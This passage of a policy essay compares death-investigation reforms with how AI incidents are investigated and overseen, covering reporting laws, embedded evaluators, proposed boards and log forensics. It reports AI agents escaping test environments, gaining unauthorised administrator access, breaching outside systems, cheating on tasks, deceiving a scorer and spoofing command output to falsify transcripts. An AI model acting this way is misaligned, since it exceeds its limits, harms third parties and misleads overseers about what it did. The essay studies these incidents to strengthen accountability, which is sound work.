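After Charles Smith's errors, Ontario focused on supervision. It created a register of pathologists allowed to perform autopsies for coroners, and in 2010 a Death Investigation Oversight Council began supervising the chief coroner and chief forensic pathologist. The council could hear complaints and advise both officials, so people with doubts could go to someone other than those who had protected Smith. But it could not correct a ruling and its recommendations were not binding. In 2019 the province's auditor general criticised its oversight as ineffective.

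England and Wales gave coroners a national head, the Chief Coroner, a post first filled in 2012. The Chief Coroner is a judge who issues guidance, oversees training and must consent to new appointments. Local councils still choose and pay coroners, so the office limits local influence without ending it. Parliament also gave families a right to appeal to the Chief Coroner against a coroner's decisions, but repealed it before it took effect. Families who want to overturn an inquest must still persuade the High Court, as the Hillsborough families did.

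Since September 2024, a medical examiner has also had to review every death in England and Wales that no coroner investigates. These examiners are senior doctors who check another doctor's account of the cause of death, speak to the family and send suspicious cases to a coroner, a different role from that of American medical examiners. The review is hard to avoid because a death normally cannot be registered without it. But the examiners usually work for National Health Service hospitals and may review deaths that happened in their own hospital. The rule that they must not have treated the patient does not make them independent of their employer.

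### The limits of a second autopsy

A second review works best when the reviewer can see everything the first investigator saw, which a second autopsy rarely allows. *Second Autopsies* (Aiken and Nashelsky, 2023) reports that the first pathologist has already removed the clothes, washed the body and perhaps kept the brain or heart. Handling the body can also push blood into the tissues, where it looks like bruising. If officers may have choked someone, the most important evidence is in the neck, and the first pathologist may have kept parts of the neck too.

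The second pathologist's independence is also a problem. Families or their lawyers usually choose and pay this pathologist, often because they already distrust the first finding. A rough estimate is that fewer than about 75 people a year in the United States have a second autopsy. Only 22 of the 102 offices in the survey behind the better-known figures replied, and some pathologists think second autopsies are more common.

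Aiken and Nashelsky want the first office to share its photographs, tissue samples and test results unless the law prevents it. In a cheaper alternative they describe, one office delays some autopsies by 24 hours so that the family can send a doctor to watch. The doctor sees the body before anyone has cut it, and the office cannot later misdescribe what they both saw. But the family has only a day to find a suitable doctor and may have to pay for one. If the first examination left good records, another pathologist may be able to settle the dispute by reviewing them, without examining the body again.

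### A duty of candour for British officials

Most of these reforms protect the investigator. The proposed Hillsborough Law, formally the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, would instead put a duty on the officials who hold the evidence. It would require public authorities and their staff to be truthful with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, and to volunteer relevant information. An official who deliberately or recklessly broke the duty could go to prison for up to two years. The bill would also extend free legal representation to families at inquests involving public bodies.

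This would fill the legal gap that ended the trial over the altered Hillsborough statements. The penalty matters because, without enforcement, a duty would add little to the promises of openness that public bodies already make. But prosecutors would still need to prove what an official knew, which is difficult when colleagues tell the same false story, as Biko's interrogators did.

The government introduced the bill in September 2025. In January 2026 it postponed the remaining debates in the House of Commons after families and campaigners objected to how the duty of candour would apply to the intelligence services. They feared that the heads of those services could decide what their officers disclosed. The bill had not become law at that point, so it does not yet show whether such a duty works.

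### What the National Academies recommended in 2025

In 2009 the National Academies recommended abolishing coroners. Their October 2025 report, which concentrates on deaths in custody, makes twenty recommendations but does not repeat that one. Instead, it asks Congress to pay for experiments that would give coroners better access to forensic pathologists, perhaps by letting small offices pool their resources. This is less ambitious but more realistic, given how few states have replaced coroners with medical examiners since 1980.

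The central recommendation on independence is for Congress and state legislatures to require that every death in custody go to a certified forensic pathologist with no ties to law enforcement or the institution where the person died. The pathologist would decide how thorough an examination the case needed, and some cases would go to a pathologist from another jurisdiction. The proposal is stricter than California's new law, which still lets a coroner without medical training make the ruling.

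The committee also wanted outsiders to check more of the work. Every office would arrange a rigorous review of at least 10 per cent of its cases each year, including deaths in custody. Health departments would examine the deaths in custody as a group, and state attorneys general would carry out regular audits where the results were concerning. Maryland audited its rulings only after a famous trial, so routine checks would be much better.

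Other recommendations concern standards, including licences for death investigators, specific national definitions of the five manners of death, and a box on the death certificate for deaths in custody. Shared definitions could expose some improper rulings, because a sheriff would find it harder to defend a ruling of "accident" as a difference of opinion if every office defined "homicide" the same way.

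The committee asked Congress to help pay for buildings, equipment, training and staff, and to reimburse states and counties for autopsies on people who die in custody. Federal payment would make it harder to justify skipping an autopsy because of its cost, though a county could still choose the pathologist. Arnold Ventures, the Just Trust for Education and Universal Music Group sponsored the study (Self, 2025, *System that Investigates and Provides Determinations of Cause and Manner of Deaths*). The first two support criminal justice reform, so they were not neutral, but the committee's main factual complaints match those of the pathologists' association.

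The twenty recommendations are not binding, and most of them depend on Congress, which did not fund the 2009 plan. Even a state that adopted all of them would struggle to show that its findings had improved, because nobody measures how often rulings are correct.

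## Who can investigate AI incidents today, and who may limit them?

As of December 2026, the company that built an AI system still investigates almost every incident involving it. Laws in Europe and the United States increasingly require companies to report incidents to a government office, but seldom provide for an outside investigator. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms those companies accepted. Members of Congress have proposed several public boards, but none exists yet. Lawmakers have taken far fewer powers from AI developers than forensic reformers took from the police.

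### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as hiring, separately from the general-purpose models that run chatbots and agents. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national regulator and then investigate it. Article 73 gives the evidence some protection by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so this protection will have little practical effect for some time.

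Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. A company that follows the code reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, sends updates at least every four weeks, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must also provide its own analysis of the root causes. The Commission can also demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse.

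These are the strongest powers that any government now has over a company's account of an AI incident, but they have two gaps. Neither the company nor the AI Office has to publish the report, and the Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company does not have to explain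 the causes, and the law does not give the office power to investigate them. The state keeps the reports out of its public records system, and from 2027 the office will give legislators an anonymised annual summary. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation.

It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under this law. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses). Some agents tried to deceive an imagined scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test falls under the law's exemption for tests designed to provoke deception.

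New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office to receive the reports within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A regulator used to inspecting banks may ask harder questions than an emergency office would, but the reports will still be the companies' own accounts.

Under all of these rules, the deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report very late without breaking the law. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and, according to the prime minister, told his government on September 10 by emailing its findings to a general inbox.

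The state laws may also not last. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. It would let members of the public as well as developers submit confidential reports, but it omits the whistleblower protections that an earlier federal bill contained. An engineer who reported that her employer's account of an incident was incomplete would therefore have no new protection against losing her job.

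### The federal practices of October 2026

The American government started to build its own reporting process after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model had instructions to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It later put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. His department also buys AI from some of the companies that would be reporting to it.

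The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

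The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting. If OpenAI had followed the last practice in July, it would have had to look harder at why agents had gained administrator access before it resumed the tests two days later. But companies can ignore the practices without penalty, and those that follow them still investigate themselves.

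They also decide how to classify an event. The definition excludes cases where an outside attacker directed the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. This distinction is sensible because an attack and a loss of control need different remedies. But a company would look better as the victim of an attack, and an outsider without the transcripts would struggle to challenge that classification.

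Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. In another case he describes, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A detailed account of why detection took two months would help other companies, but also anyone who wanted to sue Anthropic.

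### Who can make OpenAI answer?

OpenAI has received questions about the Hugging Face attack from many officials, only some of whom can force it to reply. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a letter asking the company to release its logs to the public and answer questions by August 24. OpenAI responded, but according to a follow-up letter from the office, it did not say how many earlier incidents occurred in May and June, whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, or how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its limits. Members of Congress cannot punish a company for an incomplete answer to a letter.

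Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote on September 9 that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. He added that changes at the company had reportedly made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit. As a member of the Senate minority, he could not compel evidence or testimony by subpoena without help from the other party.

Subpoenas would be most useful for finding out what managers knew. Fortune reported that researchers who studied the hijacked German website thought OpenAI's employees had probably learned what the agents were doing and shut them down. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the incident and did not disclose it. The company's internal messages could settle the question, but outsiders cannot see them.

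State attorneys general can usually demand such records under consumer protection laws, and the Federal Trade Commission has similar powers. Fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, opened a joint inquiry in early August (Whitford, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Alabama, one of the fifteen states, announced its own investigation later that month (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

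These officials do not depend on OpenAI for access or money, so their inquiries are more independent than METR's. But they look for violations of law, and they may settle a case without publishing the evidence. Most state attorneys general are also elected, so voters' opinions could influence what they investigate and conclude, as with coroners and COVID-19.

Congress may soon use its own investigative powers. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, consumer groups demanded an investigation in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). At a House hearing on December 2, Democrats promised to begin investigating AI companies in January, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). A committee's majority can issue subpoenas and question witnesses in public. But it also chooses its targets for political reasons,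 and few of its staff could read a thousand transcripts.

Coroners have compelled a technology company to produce data in at least one important case, though it concerned social media, not a chatbot. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her inquest was delayed until 2022, partly because getting her Instagram records from Meta took so long. The coroner found that the material had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the British communications regulator demand such records to help a coroner investigate a child's death, and a 2025 law added a way to make companies preserve them. Neither power applies to the death of an adult, and the 2023 Act did not clearly cover every chatbot.

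### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessor can negotiate access before an incident occurs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

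Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Like bank examiners, they are present every day, which should make it harder for a company to select what they see. But a bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to the bank's records. METR's staff have an agreement with Anthropic, and the two organisations would decide whether to continue it after a damaging report.

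OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

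These terms improve on the July investigation in one respect, because the evaluators are already inside OpenAI when something goes wrong. But the terms leave the company some control over scope and publication. Delaying publication can be justified, for example while engineers fix a weakness that other attackers could exploit. A delay can also postpone bad news until after a product launch or a vote in Congress, and someone who reads only the final report may not know that the company asked for the delay.

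Using four assessors makes it harder for OpenAI to silence all of them, but perhaps none of them has permission to look at the whole problem. Their interests also need watching, since Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has invested in Goodfire, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Few people can do this work. Ontario had a similar shortage for children's autopsies, and officials there depended so heavily on Charles Smith that they protected him.

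| Arrangement | Who investigates | Who holds the evidence | What is in scope | Who pays or can dismiss the investigator | Who controls the published finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The company, though the Commission can appoint experts | The company, subject to the Commission's demands | Serious incidents with the most capable models | The company, for its own investigators | Nobody has to publish |
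| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | Defined critical safety incidents | The company | The state releases anonymised summaries |
| Federal voluntary practices | The company | The company, in tamper-resistant logs | Control incidents and near misses | The company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | METR staff | Anthropic, with broad access for METR | What the agreement covers | METR employs them, but access depends on the agreement | METR, after narrow redactions |
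| Assessors at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | OpenAI | What OpenAI and each assessor agree | Each employs its own staff, but access depends on OpenAI | The assessor, after redactions and possible delay |

### The public boards that Congress might create

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that in early September experts called for a federal agency to investigate AI breakouts. Later that month Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to Johnson, the president would choose the board's five members, subject to the Senate's approval. Each would serve for five years, and at most three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses but would not assign legal fault. It would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts.

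Markey's board would have much more power than METR had in July. It could question the managers who let the tests continue, and examine both the company's conduct and gaps in government oversight. But the hacks it reviews would be those that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. The visa applications might qualify. An attack on a private company such as Hugging Face might not, unless the board treated it as a near miss or a weakness in the AI supply chain, which the bill would also let it investigate.

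A bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), published in July, would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's director would select some of the members. The bill sets rules on members' terms and allows their removal for breaking a conflict-of-interest policy. This addresses members' conflicts of interest but does less about the department's own interests, since a commerce secretary who wants American AI companies to succeed might not welcome a report that damages one.

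In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Support from both parties gives the idea a better chance of becoming law than Markey's bill has on its own. But a review board can be anything from a volunteer panel, a model that has already failed once, to an agency with subpoena power.

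Other bills would help an investigator do its work but would not establish one. Office of Rep. Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a requirement to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the commerce secretary. Moran, a Texas Republican, also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July and described in Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The act would make companies preserve forensic records of an incident, including the model itself. OpenAI kept an encrypted copy of its research model, but no investigator had a right to use it.

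### How the air crash investigators work with manufacturers

Markey's plan matches the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes and other transport accidents, in having five members, five-year terms and a limit of three members from each party. The NTSB started inside the Department of Transportation, but Congress separated it in 1974, declaring that an agency could do this work properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from any other. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and Congress funds it directly.

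The NTSB could not investigate a modern airliner alone. It has only about 400 employees, and the people who understand an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. So it runs what it calls the party system:

1. The NTSB invites organisations whose staff, products or work were involved in the accident to become parties. They must be able to supply people with technical knowledge. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages may not take part.
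2. Engineers from the parties join groups on subjects such as engines or flight controls. An NTSB investigator leads each group.
3. The groups collect and record the facts. Parties see the evidence as it comes in, but may not release it without permission.
4. The parties can send the NTSB their own proposed findings. NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

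The NTSB, like METR, depends on the company under investigation for expertise, but unlike METR it decides who takes part, what the investigation covers and when to publish. It also makes most of the evidence public. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told its final meeting on the January 2025 midair collision near Washington that the public file ran to more than 19,000 pages. Outsiders can use a file like that to check findings in a way they can't with thirty approved quotations.

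The system's best-known failure followed the loss of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that vapour in the central fuel tank had ignited, probably because of an electrical fault. One question was how the tank got hot enough for that to happen. In 1980, Boeing had studied overheating in the central tank of the US Air Force's version of the 747, but it did not give the NTSB the study until 1999, almost three years into the investigation. The company said it had overlooked the document, which came from its military business. Whether or not Boeing withheld the study deliberately, the NTSB's subpoena power had not helped, because investigators did not know the study existed.

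RAND, a research institute, reviewed the party system at the NTSB's request in *Safety in the Skies* (2000). It found an inherent conflict of interest when a company helps investigate a crash for which it may later have to pay damages. A party also sees the evidence early, which helps it prepare a defence, while the victims' families are excluded. RAND did not recommend abolishing the system, since nobody else had the necessary knowledge. It wanted the NTSB to draw more on universities, government laboratories and other experts without a stake in the result.

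After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, Boeing could not find records of the work on the panel. It supplied a full list of the workers who might have done it only after NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained to senators two months later. When a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters that June, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information. The NTSB did not need Boeing's consent to complain or to cut off access. If an AI company withheld logs from an embedded assessor, the assessor could complain or leave, but leaving would end the assessment.

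The NTSB model transfers only partly to AI, because investigators would have less control over the evidence. Aircraft manufacturers rarely control the crash site, and the flight recorders go to the NTSB's own laboratory. The site of an AI incident is usually the company's servers, so an AI board with the NTSB's exact powers would still arrive after the company had collected the evidence.

### A board that lost its members in one day

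The Cyber Safety Review Board is a closer but cautionary precedent for AI. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to examine major cyberattacks. It sat inside the Department of Homeland Security, and its members were government officials and security experts from private companies. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

In 2024 the board reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American officials' email because of a series of avoidable mistakes at Microsoft, and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had published an explanation of the breach that it later learned was inaccurate, but it corrected the explanation only after the board asked repeatedly. A board without legal powers can therefore still get results when a company fears looking uncooperative, especially if the government is one of its largest customers.

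The board was weaker on scope. Biden's order told it to begin with the Russian attack that spread through the software company SolarWinds, but its first review, published in 2022, concerned a different flaw, and it never completed one on SolarWinds. Its membership also caused difficulties, because the deputy chair worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft. At a Senate hearing on how to strengthen the board (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024), Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that subpoenas would help when companies had a profit motive to protect information, though another witness disagreed. The Washington Times (2024) said that conflicts of interest would be hard to eliminate because security experts move between government and industry so often.

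In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed everyone on the board while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies. This Week Health's *Senate Democrats Push to Reinstate Cyber Safety Review Board Amid Cyber Threats* reports that four Democratic senators later called for the board's return. They described it as vital to national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

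The Salt Typhoon inquiry stopped when the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees at once. Because the dismissals covered every committee, they are not evidence that anyone wanted to stop this inquiry. The next administration could dismiss the board's members without anyone's agreement because the board existed under a president's order rather than a statute.

### Can Congress protect members from dismissal?

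A statute would protect a new board better, but it might not protect the board's members from removal. By law, the president may remove a member of the NTSB only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 Trump still removed Alvin Brown, the board's vice-chair, who sued.

For ninety years, such clauses rested on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over a policy disagreement. But in 2020 the Court ruled that Congress could not give the same protection to the single director of a consumer finance agency. In 2025 it let President Trump keep dismissed members of two labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. That September it did the same with Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, and agreed to hear her case to decide whether such protections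 were constitutional.

Designers of an AI board would therefore be unwise to rely on a clause that limits dismissal. A five-year term limits how long a member can serve without reappointment, but doesn't guarantee five years in office. The limit of three members from one party doesn't guarantee balance either, because a president can remove the other party's members and leave their seats empty. An AI investigator would need protection from dismissal more than most, since several of the companies it might criticise deal directly with the White House. New York's medical examiner in 1918 had a sounder safeguard in one respect, because Mayor Hylan could choose only from candidates who had passed an examination.

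### The case against a new agency

Republicans and industry groups argued at the December hearing that the government should first use the laws it has. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked where existing laws were inadequate. He also doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, because he expected the technology to look entirely different by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours new technology, urged Congress to use its own oversight powers and the Federal Trade Commission.

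Burlison's point about speed is a strong objection to detailed technical rules but a weaker one to an investigative board. A board can ask who approved a test and what the logs contain without having to predict how AI will develop. The NTSB, for example, did not need a new statute when airlines introduced jets with computerised controls.

Chilson told the committee that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He concluded that the law can hold those people to a standard of reasonable care. Nguyen and colleagues take a similar view, though they want much tougher treatment of AI companies. But a court can decide whether OpenAI's staff took reasonable care only if somebody finds out what they knew on June 27 and July 7.

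Existing criminal law fits these cases badly. CyberScoop notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires that someone intended to enter a computer without authorisation. But in many of the reported incidents, no person asked the agent to break in. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misled customers about its security, and private companies that were harmed can sue for damages. Neither has a duty to explain an incident if the company misled nobody and the victim prefers to settle.

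There are better reasons to be cautious about a new board. It would have to hire people whom AI companies pay far more, and might end up borrowing most of its experts from those companies. It would hold copies of models and logs that foreign governments would like to steal. Engineers who expect a federal investigator to read their messages may write less down, which is why Congress barred the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would make companies more candid, but it would also leave victims to prove what happened on their own, often against a company that holds all the records.

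## Which safeguards would work for AI incidents?

Whoever investigates an AI incident, whether a public board or an evaluator inside the company, needs protection at all five points of control. The failures in death investigation suggest seven safeguards: prompt notice to an outside body, secure custody of the evidence, an investigator whom the company does not choose, a scope that the investigator sets, money and tenure that no party can cut, publication without a veto, and random second reviews. Custody matters most, because even a fully independent investigator will reach wrong conclusions from a false or partial record. Nobody has tried all seven on AI incidents, so what follows is inferred from death investigations and early technical research.

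### Prompt notice to an outside body

Managers of Virginia's state mental institutions decided which deaths an outsider would review until the legislature required a medical examiner to review every death there. For most near misses, AI companies still decide whether an outsider will review them.

A notice rule would work best if it named events that need little interpretation, such as an agent obtaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, reaching the internet from a closed test, or entering another organisation's systems. The company would send a short notice within a day or two, even if it did not yet know the cause. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under EU law, a business that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the system's provider before it tells the authorities, which gives the provider a head start. The paper proposes telling both at the same time.

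The main drawback is false alarms, which the outside body would have to sort through. A harder problem is that a company cannot report what it has not noticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, Anthropic needed that scan to find four tests in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation. One took place in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. A strict reporting duty could therefore place the greatest burden on the companies that search most carefully.

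Lawmakers could require regular searches and accept notices from employees, customers and victims. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### Custody of the evidence

Bennet Omalu misjudged Daniel Humphreys's death because he lacked one printout, and South Yorkshire Police amended 164 statements before the Hillsborough investigators read them. To prevent the same problems in AI incident investigations, somebody must save the whole record early and make any later change visible.

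*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out what developers should keep. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The table draws on both and adds records of staff decisions.

| Evidence | What investigators could learn from it | Main threat to it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory of the AI chips | The model's internal state at one moment | Later requests overwrite it |
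| The full input, including the developer's standing instructions and any documents the agent retrieved | What the agent had read when it acted | It usually vanishes after the request unless the company logs it |
| Transcripts, with a time for every action | What the agent wrote, did and saw | Routine deletion, system resets and tampering |
| Tool and network logs from outside the agent's machine | What the machine actually did | Nobody switched them on |
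| Access logs | Which people and agents opened or changed files, including the evidence itself | Someone with administrator rights edits them |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), version, settings and random seed | Whether the same model would do the same thing again | The company updates or retires the model |
| Training data, feedback and change logs | How the behaviour arose | Usually only the developer has them |
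| Alerts, approvals and staff messages | What people knew and decided | Routine deletion |

Small omissions from records can matter. The transcripts that METR received from OpenAI gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When it tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could make an attack seem to come before the alert that should have stopped it.

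Companies also delete records to save money and protect privacy. In 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. A notice of an incident should also stop all deletion of related records.

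### How a fingerprint reveals a change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. An investigator who fingerprints a transcript on the day of an incident can fingerprint it again a year later and compare the two results to see whether anyone has altered it.

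Engineers protect a growing log by chaining the fingerprints, so that each one depends on its own entry and on the previous fingerprint. If e₄₀ is the fortieth entry and H is the hash function, the fortieth fingerprint is h₄₀ = H(h₃₉, e₄₀). Altering entry 40 therefore changes every fingerprint from the fortieth onwards. But a company that holds the whole chain could alter the entry and recalculate those fingerprints. To rule this out, the company must regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody else.

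The outsider does not need to see the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes how a fingerprint stored outside the company can prove that a record existed and has not changed, while the sensitive content stays inside. This takes few resources and avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen.

A fingerprint does not show that the record was true or complete to begin with. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's log passes every fingerprint check and lists three emails, but the mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that was not logged, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao also proves that if an agent could break a rule without changing any record outside its operator's control, no investigator could confirm that it had obeyed, because the evidence would look the same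 either way.

The remedy is a second record, kept by a system that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. This is not yet normal practice. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in all of them only the software driving the agent wrote the record. When the researchers altered some records, even the best reader noticed only half the changes. In a test from the same research that Zhao describes, a chain of fingerprints caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

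The strongest objection to custody rules is that they protect only what a company records, and a company that fears an inquiry may record less. The law would therefore have to set minimum requirements for what companies record. The EU's logging duties for high-risk systems will begin in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao points out that they do not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

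### Why investigators may need to rerun the model

In July 2026 METR proposed the access that outside investigators should have after a serious incident. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, they would:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened;
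- interview staff;
- use AI classifiers to search the training data, for instance to count similar incidents during training.

For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how it influenced the model's behaviour.

Investigators can rerun an incident to learn things that the transcript doesn't show. For example, they could run both the original task and a solvable version many times, keeping everything else the same, when agents have cheated on an impossible task. If the agents cheated far less often on the solvable version, the impossibility of the original task would be a likely cause of the cheating. A single rerun would show little, because the same model can behave differently each time.

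Reruns can also test whether a transcript is genuine, although they rarely reproduce it exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions may depend on the chip and on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

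Their own method feeds the recorded text back into the model instead of having the model write it again. The checker uses the original random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, and compares each recorded token with the one the model would have chosen. More than 98 per cent matched when the text was genuine. When someone had secretly used a cheaper, compressed version of the model, the method detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It should also detect a forged passage in a transcript, though the experiments did not involve agents that tampered with their records.

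The check works only if the company has kept the exact weights, settings, input and seed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the version that produced it. Without it, an outsider could be testing the wrong version if the company has updated the model since the incident.

Even a perfect match between the transcript and what the model wrote and received would not reveal the falsification METR found at OpenAI. Some agents had made it look as if they were running one command while the machine ran another. In METR's example, an agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" coming back. The model did write that command and receive that output, so the transcript would pass the check. Investigators would need a separate record of what the machine did to detect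 the substitution.

Reruns are expensive, especially if investigators have to retrain a large model without some of its data. They may also be dangerous. A model that escaped from its developer's test environment could escape from an investigator's, so only a few well-protected laboratories should attempt such reruns.

### An investigator whom the company does not choose

An AI company that picks its own assessor after each incident puts that assessor in the position of Steven Hayne, whom Mississippi's coroners hired case by case.

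A public body could instead keep a list of qualified teams and assign serious incidents by rotation or lottery. It would first check each team for investments in the company, recent jobs there, free computing credits and current work as an embedded assessor. The company could object to a named person and give reasons, but could not choose the replacement. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts might supply some of the names, but it could not handle investigations alone. The panel can warn regulators about a model, but *The Law of Stop* notes that it has no power of its own to compel access.

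The public would have to pay teams to stay trained and available between incidents. Investigators are also very scarce, and a team chosen by lot might know little about the system involved. The NTSB's party system partly addresses the lack of expertise by having company engineers work under an outsider's direction.

### A scope the investigator can widen

An AI company can narrow an inquiry with a date range or a list of approved questions, much as the coroner's 3.15 pm cut-off narrowed the first Hillsborough inquest.

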